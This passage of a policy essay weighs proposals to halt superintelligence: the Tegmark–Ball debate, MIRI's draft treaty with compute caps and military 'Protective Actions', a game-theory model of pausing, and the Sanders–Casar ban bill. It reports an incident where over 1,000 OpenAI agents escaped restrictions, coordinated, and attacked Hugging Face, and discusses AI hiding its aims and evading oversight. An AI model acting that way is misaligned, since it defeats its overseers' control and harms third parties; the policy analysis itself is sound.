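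Most of these demands resemble how governments regulate drug makers or airlines. Aguirre's language is less consistent. He wrote that the companies had "lost control of their products", which were "committing crimes". The first phrase describes AI as a product, but the second implies it is an agent, since only an agent can commit a crime. Mixing the two is effective rhetoric, but makes it hard to tell whether he wants a regulator to inspect AI as a machine or contain it as an opponent.

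### Drugs, aircraft and restaurants

Tegmark has made the most developed attempt to present the prohibition as ordinary regulation. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* (Bhatti, 2025) summarises his November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy. Companies must meet safety standards before they sell a drug, fly passengers in a new aircraft or open a restaurant, so in Tegmark's view the United States regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. He would require AI companies to show independent experts that a system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, overthrow the government or escape human control. The experts would weigh the system's risks against its benefits, and companies would compete to meet the standard first.

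The comparison works well for the burden of proof. Nobody calls the FDA's approval rule a ban on medicine, and Russell's remark that the statement is not a ban makes sense for the same reason. The restriction on silicone implants is a precedent for a halt with the same burden of proof.

The comparison with drug approval works less well for what the experts would judge. The FDA considers a particular drug, at a known dose, for a named disease. In the trial that ended sales of Vioxx, researchers could compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. The 2025 statement requires agreement about a whole class of systems that nobody has built, and the prohibition would prevent anyone from building one to test. Scientists would have to rely on weaker models, much as drug companies test on animals before they treat people. A drug company can then give a small dose to a few volunteers,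 but someone who thinks the first uncontrolled superintelligence would be irreversible cannot accept an equivalent test.

Tegmark accepts that societies have usually learned safety from accidents, and thinks this worked because even thalidomide harmed only a small part of humanity. He thinks a failure of superintelligence could make people permanently lose control of their future, so he compares it to nuclear weapons. The comparison with drugs justifies testing before release, but it doesn't by itself justify halting development before there is anything to test. That also requires believing that a single failure could be irreversible.

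Nuclear power fits the statement better than drugs do, because regulators judge a reactor's design before anyone builds it. Tegmark cites a requirement that operators show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI researchers have little comparable data. According to Bhatti, Tegmark cites his own research in which people supervised advanced AI with the help of other AI, and the method failed 92% of the time even under optimistic assumptions. That is a reason to distrust the method, but nobody can check the figure against a real superintelligence.

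He also calls recursive self-improvement a digital form of gain-of-function research and asks why only the biological kind faces binding rules. But the American rules mostly apply to researchers who receive federal funding.

Ball objected that the FDA approves discrete products for specific uses, while one AI model may be used to write software, diagnose patients and plan a business. Governments regulate particular uses of computers, such as banking systems and medical devices, rather than computers in general. Ball also feared that threatened industries and unions would use a licensing system to block competitors. These are good reasons to keep the tests narrow, but Ball supports regulating systems that could help people make biological weapons or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. Testers can look for either ability without knowing what customers will do with the model. He and Tegmark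 agree on more than the title of their debate suggests, and disagree mainly about whether to prohibit a general level of intelligence.

The statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition have no counterpart in drug law. The FDA decides on the evidence even if experts disagree, as its advisers did over Vioxx. The statement requires broad scientific consensus, which is a much higher bar, and names no body to judge when scientists have reached it. A determined minority could keep the prohibition in place for decades. Supporters may think this is justified when the possible loss is extinction.

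Drug regulators can approve a drug without public consent because each patient decides whether to take it, and volunteers agree to join a trial. Nobody could opt out of living alongside superintelligence, which is a serious argument for asking everyone. The 2019 proposal on heritable gene editing, which would have required broad agreement within each country, is a closer precedent than drug approval. Neither that proposal nor the 2025 statement included a way to measure agreement. Only 16% of the Americans in the institute's poll were ready to accept superhuman AI under current conditions, and the statement does not specify how far that number would have to rise or whether people in other countries would count. Opinion could also change for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance if an AI system cured a common cancer.

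### Prohibiting something that does not exist

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the effects of AI at Stanford University, answered Miotti in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Taken literally, the subtitle is wrong. Many countries ban human cloning, although nobody is known to have cloned a human, and US policy already denies federal money for creating mirror organisms.

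Hunt offered a British example in the Lords. According to the Church Times, he had been impressed by another peer's point that the Warnock committee set standards for in vitro fertilisation long before science made it possible. In fact, the first baby conceived by the method was born in 1978, and the committee reported in 1984. But the example still shows that lawmakers can prohibit something in advance. The committee also recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, at a time when nobody could keep one alive for nearly that long. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and scientists did not come close to it until 2016.

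Kaplan's better argument is that superintelligence would be hard to recognise. He thinks intelligence is a matter of judgment, more like beauty than a quantity, and that no clear test separates superintelligence from current AI. An inspector also can't tell research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced research, so an effective ban would have to stop all of that research and withdraw today's leading models too. Ball made a similar point with an imaginary future model that solves centuries-old mathematical problems, writes better software than any engineer and speeds up science, but threatens nobody. A broad definition of superintelligence would prohibit this valuable model, while one narrow enough to allow it might not prohibit anything.

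The institute's own documents define superintelligence inconsistently. In the preamble, it must significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release it need only outperform them at "most". A system that was superb at mathematics, law and programming but poor at interpreting pictures might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

Tegmark replies that a safety standard can name the harms without defining superintelligence. This would work in practice, but it changes the proposal. Regulators would examine every powerful system for dangerous abilities, and could reject one that was far from superintelligent or approve one that was better than people at everything. Kaplan, too, wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, but he disagrees with Tegmark about whether a machine could ever have goals of its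 own. He thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face merely completed an assigned task and reported the results. That may be true, but a regulator would have reason to stop such a system whether or not it had its own goals.

Another reply is that a one-sentence appeal need not contain a legal definition, because the drafters of treaties and bills can supply one. The Warnock committee chose a 14-day limit on embryo research partly because days are easy to count, although an embryo does not change suddenly on its fifteenth day. Lawmakers could likewise pick a measurable limit for AI, such as an amount of training compute, without settling what intelligence is. To be safe, they would have to set it well below the point where they expected superintelligence, so it would also stop many systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Supporters may accept this broader ban, but the sentence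 they signed does not call for it.

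## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition in one sentence but did not include a draft law. A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles for governments to adapt. They describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the same limits on training.

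The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first two members of its Executive Council. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement from day to day, and each council member could veto the body's decisions. Other countries could join the coalition, but the council could amend the treaty without their votes.

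### What the agreement would stop

| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 operations in a training run | The developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| 10^23 operations in a post-training run | Prohibition |
| 10^24 operations in any training run | Prohibition |
| Computing power of 16 H100 chips in one cluster | The owner must register the chips and keep them in a monitored facility |

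The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 for the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. People could keep using existing models, partly because many have published weights that no treaty could recall. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop developers from greatly improving those models.

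Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check how the chips were being used. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

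A cap on compute alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations would match what 10^24 achieves now in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can complete a run of that size in a week. The agreement therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

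To enforce these limits, officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

### A laboratory above the cap

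At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a laboratory in a member country with 1,000 H100s could train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 took, in 35 days. The agreement would prohibit this run. The Technical Body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical software or self-driving cars, but a general-purpose model would be unlikely to qualify. The cap would apply to the whole run even if the laboratory divided it among several sites.

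The laboratory could instead propose a run of 8 × 10^23 operations, which would take about nine days. It would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing before it began, even if the laboratory was in Texas. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if these copies showed worrying abilities.

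A laboratory could also improve an existing model with up to 10^23 operations of post-training, again with approval above 10^22. That limit applies to each run, and the draft does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A laboratory could therefore try to avoid approval by splitting the work into runs just below 10^22. It could keep selling its existing models and running them on its registered chips, but its engineers could not look for a more efficient way to train the next one.

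### From one failure to a worldwide halt

These rules are much stricter than those for drugs or aircraft. The reasoning behind them comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book's website presents the institute's draft as a proposal that would address the core of the problem, in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Scher called the book one of the core motivations for a treaty in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

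Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully specify or inspect the goals it acquires. If a system far more capable than people had goals that did not include human survival, it could defeat any attempt to stop it, and nobody would be alive to learn from the accident.

If one such failure anywhere would be final, a country gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but others did not, the pause might last a couple of years. Coalition members would therefore refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them.

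If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions", from sabotaging its computers to bombing its data centres. Except in an emergency, they could do so only after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. A state taking such action would have to explain its target publicly and stop once the threat had ended. MIRI notes that members would not have to enforce the ban on non-members themselves, but could not obstruct reasonable efforts by others. Yudkowsky had argued for strikes on data centres in 2023. Scher and colleagues justify them as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many lawyers would accept self-defence only against an armed attack that had happened or was imminent.

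The halt also has to come early, because nobody knows which training run would be fatal and because waiting makes the agreement harder to enforce. Once a model can do AI research, inspectors have to watch what existing models are doing as well as stop new training, and Scher and colleagues think this is much harder. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry, so that judgment may already be out of date.

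Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined the book's argument as safety engineers would examine the case for operating a dangerous machine. They found that its conclusion rests on four claims:

- Current techniques can produce superintelligence. Models have improved with more compute and data, but the trend may not continue that far.
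- The result would not be aligned with human survival. In experiments, some trained agents pursued the wrong goal in unfamiliar surroundings, but researchers dispute whether this applies to language models.
- It would overpower human control. The evidence includes analyses of how an AI could use cyberattacks, money and human helpers.
- The first lethal failure would be final, and a misaligned system would hide its aims until it was too late to stop it.

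The evidence is therefore uneven, and much of it is theory or analogy, since nobody has built such a system. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could dismiss every serious objection. But even if all four claims are true, the case for a treaty depends on two more, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it is needed now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues these two "far less fully".

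The draft agreement does more to support the claim about timing. Besides the difficulty of monitoring capable models, Scher and colleagues point out that chips are spreading and that governments may start building secret data centres. Their case for a treaty over other remedies is weaker. They argue that licensing would fail because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either, that defences might come too late, and that using AI to solve alignment would be a gamble. These are good reasons to doubt the alternatives, but a treaty could fail too, and they admit that its success is hard to predict.

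Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues ask readers to accept less, arguing that even a 10% chance of that would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Almost any treaty is worth trying if extinction is nearly certain, but at 10%, supporters have to show that the treaty would remove much of that risk without adding a comparable risk of war or tyranny.

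### When a state would gain by stopping

The usual objection to a moratorium is that each country would do better to keep racing whatever its rival does. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues that AI development is "a race to suicide", so leaders who understood the danger would stop. It concedes that a state might still race if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A stable treaty therefore depends on how likely governments think each outcome is.

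Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled the choice as a game between two states. One of the authors is Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe costs both states C. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A win by a state that pauses is always safe. A state's expected payoff is

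P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own victory would be safe and r is the same chance for its rival. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

Suppose two equally capable states are in a contest where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff becomes 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is 0.57, more than it would get by pausing, if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (C = 1), but only 0.33 if a catastrophe is three times as bad (C = 3).

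Once C exceeds about 1.6, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause any longer. But until C reaches about 8.9, neither gains by stopping alone, so a race can also continue. Between those values, each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to do the same, and inspections could give it reason to expect that. Above 8.9, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

If one state is ahead and would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, it would keep to a mutual pause at any positive cost of catastrophe (C). The follower would do so only if C exceeded about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of overtaking. China is currently the follower, so Beijing may be harder to persuade than Washington. Sharing the benefits would lower the threshold for a stable pause. Between two equal states, it would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser kept 30% of the value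 of winning.

The formulas also fit the book's concession about odds. If racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, a pause between equals is stable only once C reaches about 2.9. If racing is certain to end in catastrophe, a pause is stable for any positive C.

Roussel and colleagues therefore refute the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but they do not show that governments are close to stopping. In their model, a pause makes superintelligence completely safe and one of the two states still wins the full prize, whereas under MIRI's agreement it might be decades before either won anything. The model also has only one round of choices and treats each country as a single actor, although an American president has to think about the next election. As evidence that governments increasingly fear catastrophe, the paper cites open letters, polls and new AI safety institutes,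 which show concern but not how a government would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the chance of supremacy.

### Can inspectors find the chips?

Two governments that distrust each other would each suspect the other of running a secret project. Scher and colleagues reply that very large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see the buildings, power lines and waste heat. They expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. Smaller clusters are harder to find, and although the treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows two years for those of 16 to 100 chips.

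A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in 12 days, but the cap is deliberately low. A training run 100 times larger than the cap would take the same cluster more than three years. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 would pass the cap in under three hours, but its chips would draw about 70 megawatts, enough to attract attention. Research is the treaty's weaker point, because a better algorithm could make a small hidden cluster dangerous, and satellites could not detect the algorithm.

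A more basic flaw is that surprise inspections would need the Executive Council's approval by consensus. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of that approval, but China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it. Scher and colleagues rely on independent checks by American and Chinese intelligence agencies, and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. A blocked inspection would at least be a warning sign, but the other side would have to act on suspicion.

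### Who would control the controllers?

The agreement would give a few officials power over the world's largest computers and the careers of many scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this power, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they say, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight. They also argue that international control, narrow legal powers and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

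This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It offers little to someone who doesn't, who would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a speculative tyranny. It also doesn't address the position of countries such as India or Brazil, which would have to accept rules that Washington and Beijing could change without them. If they refused, they would lose access to new chips. If they joined, they could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after removing or disabling their large clusters, and they could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

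### How the halt would end

The draft's articles set no condition for lifting the halt. The agreement would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power.

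Finke examined eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had served its purpose. Most of their rules on ending concern a country that wants to leave early.

He compared seven conditions for ending or loosening a cap on training compute. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness was the only one he rated highly for accuracy, meaning that it would track whether the danger had fallen. But it has little precedent and is harder to verify than a fixed time limit, which he rated low for accuracy. An absence of AI accidents would be easy to check, but it would be weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

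Finke recommends combining a deadline with conditions that experts write later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave after four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke chose this period so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

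The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, the cap eventually lapses, so those who want to keep it must persuade the others. Under MIRI's, the cap stays, and either the United States or China could block any relaxation, even out of rivalry rather than concern for safety. Anyone who believes that a single mistake would be irreversible will prefer MIRI's plan. For anyone less sure, its defect is that the cap could outlast the fear that caused it, as the restriction on silicone implants did.

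### If the worry were misuse or an arms race

Scher and colleagues invite support from people who don't fear an AI takeover. They list misuse, war, unemployment and oppression as other reasons for a halt, but think humanity would probably survive these harms. A treaty based on those reasons would be different.

| Part | As drafted | For misuse | For an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | One uncontrolled superintelligence would be final | Criminals could use powerful models | Rivals might strike first out of fear |
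| Object | Training, large chip clusters and research | Mainly release, and theft of weights | Large training runs and military uses |
| Trigger | Compute above fixed limits | Tests that find dangerous abilities | Compute above agreed limits |
| Exit condition | None in the text; proven control suggested | Working safeguards or defences | A settlement between rivals |
| Enforcer | The coalition, by force if necessary | National regulators with common standards | The United States and China, watching each other |

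The chip register would remain the most useful provision, because rivals need it to check each other and it would help police find a criminal group with a large cluster. A cap on training would also suit an arms-control treaty, but the two powers could set it above their current models, since each would mainly want to stop the other from pulling ahead. They would also have to add limits on weapons, because MIRI's draft would allow a small, specialised targeting system.

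A cap is a cruder tool for preventing misuse. It would leave existing models in use, including some that may already help attackers, while stopping new ones that might be harmless. The research restrictions would be even harder to justify on those grounds. Cheaper training puts dangerous models within reach of more people, but that is a reason to try controlling the publication of some methods before forbidding the research.

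The draft defines superintelligence entirely in terms of the successor framing, as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build one. In practice, inspectors only have to count the computing operations used in training, which they can do even if they don't believe the danger is real.

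The same official would find it much harder to justify attacking a country that had never signed. If the worry is misuse, a small state that trains a large model is a security problem, but other governments can respond with sanctions and better defences. If the worry is an arms race, that state hardly matters until it rivals the great powers. Bombing its data centre makes sense only if a single model, built anywhere, could permanently end human control.

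## The US bill to ban superintelligence and a lawsuit to halt development

No government has backed MIRI's draft treaty, but two members of Congress have sponsored a US bill with a similar aim. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

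The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft and has the same defect, since no official could safely test for it. It also writes the successor framing into the law, unlike the first definition, which concerns only how well a system performs.

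Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition than the bill they introduced. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, the sponsors' definition covered a product already released. The introduced bill covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains, and a model could qualify as AGI without doing that. This threshold is still lower than the one in the 2025 statement, which concerned AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

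The result would depend heavily on which humans the testers chose for comparison. A model that scores higher than the average adult on most written tests may still do worse than the specialists in nearly every field.

### The pause and what comes after it

According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act uses the same threshold. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100 chips would reach it in about 12 days. Like any limit on compute, the threshold can be applied without assuming anything about whether AI might replace humanity.

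The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Nobody would have to show that AI had become safer before the pause ended. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research also depended on a new policy, and it lasted more than three years. A hostile Senate could prolong the AI pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, even if every company was ready to comply.

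After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and the burden of proof would be on the developer, as it is with a new drug. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. A board of scientific and technical advisers would help write the rules.

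The bill takes its approval process from product law, but its penalties are much harsher than those a drug company normally expects. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors' first summary also included a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

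### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Even if the department wrote its rules quickly, the precursor clause could leave it few frontier models to approve. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the ability to automate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, including for use inside a company.

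Del Schlangen objected in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the clause would ban AI that people already use. The first characteristic on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and Anthropic's current Claude models are a good test of whether existing AI has it. In early November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research.

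If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been less than 1.5 times the old one. AI therefore made progress at least a third faster than it would otherwise have been. Lawyers could dispute whether a third is enough to count as "greatly" accelerating research.

The word "automate" would give them less to argue about. People ordinarily say that a washing machine automates laundry, even though someone has to load it. In that sense, a model that writes the code for an experiment, runs it and reports the result has automated a good part of AI research. METR's estimate doesn't show that Claude can do the whole job with no people involved, but only a strict reading of "automate" requires that. Since the bill refers to a capacity, Anthropic could not avoid the ban by promising to keep Claude out of its laboratories. Rival models that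 do similar engineering work would be banned too.

Schlangen's objection therefore holds on the more natural reading. On that reading, the pause might also never really end for the most capable models. A company could wait for the department to open, apply for a charter, and then learn that its best system was illegal because it was good at AI research. The company might remove that ability, and the first summary did have the department supervise such removals. Removal could work for knowledge of how to make a virus, but AI research consists mostly of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, and a model that was bad at those would be of little use to scientists in other fields.

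Schlangen also noted that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. Anyone who trains a more powerful model knows it might turn out to have a forbidden characteristic. An internal warning from the safety staff would help a prosecutor prove recklessness, which unfortunately gives managers a reason not to ask for one.

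Casar came closest to answering the objection when he introduced the bill. He said it would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited that the technology might bring "medical breakthroughs". That is reassuring about small, specialised models, but the objection concerns the most capable ones. The sponsors may not want to answer it. When they announced the bill, they complained that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, so outlawing some of those models looks more like their purpose than a drafting mistake. If so, calling the bill's effect on frontier AI a temporary pause is misleading.

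### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November Casar proposed a narrower ban, posting "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the next Congress and could win some Republican votes. When the host asked for details, he cited his existing bill with Sanders as the model, according to Reason. But that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the hard part of drafting a ban, defining what it covers, still has to be done.

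A ban on every use of AI in AI research would stop engineers from using it to find mistakes in their code. A narrower law might require a company to get a person's approval before letting a model change how its successor is trained. Inspectors could check for the approvals, but it would be harder to judge whether the person had understood the change, especially at a company that runs thousands of experiments.

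People can support such a law without seeing AI as humanity's successor. If AI speeds up research so much that outside evaluators can't finish testing one model before the next arrives, a regulator has a reason to slow that research, whatever the models might eventually become. Like a cap on training compute, such a law could attract both people who expect AI to displace humanity and people who don't.

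Neither version is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the broad bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control in the November elections, but President Trump could veto a bill. He describes AI as a race with China and has resisted calls for more government oversight.

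### Extinction, oligarchs and food trucks

Sanders and Casar gave many different reasons for a halt. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" when he introduced the bill. On a call with reporters, he also mentioned a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, a pandemic, and dangers to democracy and the financial system. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, he didn't want the future of humanity left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

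The sponsors' main example was an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when more than 1,000 of the company's agents got onto the internet without permission, exchanged messages and worked together to break the restrictions on them. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

This is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its system. It is weaker evidence for banning superintelligence, because the agents responsible were far from meeting the bill's second definition and, on most readings, didn't meet the first. The bill's provision for approving development plans would have been more relevant than the ban, since the department could have asked OpenAI how it planned to isolate the test. The precursor clause would also have been relevant, because it covers the ability to hack into computers.

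Casar's food truck comparison is similar. A city inspects a food truck's kitchen and issues a permit before the owner can sell lunch, so the comparison supports the charter that companies would need after the pause. It doesn't support the permanent ban, because cities don't ban food trucks over what they might later be able to do. To justify the ban, the sponsors need a danger that inspection can't manage, and they point to the possibility of a system that people can't control. Sanders asked Cappelletti whether anyone really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control".

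Concern about corporate power supports these rules less clearly. A ban on superintelligence would stop any company from owning one, but the charter could strengthen large AI companies against smaller competitors, because the large ones can afford the lawyers and the tests. Dean Ball had raised this problem with licensing in his debate with Tegmark. Someone worried mainly about oligarchs might prefer to tax the companies or break them up.

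The sponsors also collected endorsements from people inside the industry, who mostly cited the risk of catastrophe. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain, saying that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

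Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the pause would begin without them. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and a new cabinet department could easily take longer to open. A supporter could reply that six months without another attack is worth having, or that other countries will not negotiate seriously until one of them has stopped. If the sponsors aim to prevent superintelligence, they would have to rely on the second reply, because a delay by one country would not prevent it.

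### Stopping the buildings

On 25 March, six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centres. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, so the moratorium would slow the growth of computing power without stopping any particular model.

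The bill quotes the central demand of the 2025 statement and all four questions from the 2023 open letter, including the one about nonhuman minds that might replace us. But its list of findings begins with ten entries about well-known people, nearly all from business, and six of the ten concern jobs. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, predicts that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, expects AI surveillance to keep citizens "on their best behavior". Only the entry for Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, is plainly about extinction.

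To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require the government to approve AI products before release as "safe and effective", and as no threat to working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate;
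- let local communities reject a data centre, deny it subsidies, and require it to create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. "Safe and effective" is the standard for American drugs, and someone who thinks of AI as a product like any other could support nearly every item. Yet the moratorium would be much harder to end than the pause in the superintelligence bill. That pause could end when a department had its staff and rules, whereas the data-centre moratorium would last until Congress had enacted a large part of a left-wing economic programme. A halt can evidently be hard to lift for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as when a bill contains many ordinary grievances and requires a remedy for each.

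The enforcement powers are also ordinary. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, and would publish quarterly reports on matters such as water use and noise. The export rule is more drastic, because it would end US sales of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. At first that would probably mean almost every country, since the United States has no such laws itself.

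### The suit against five companies

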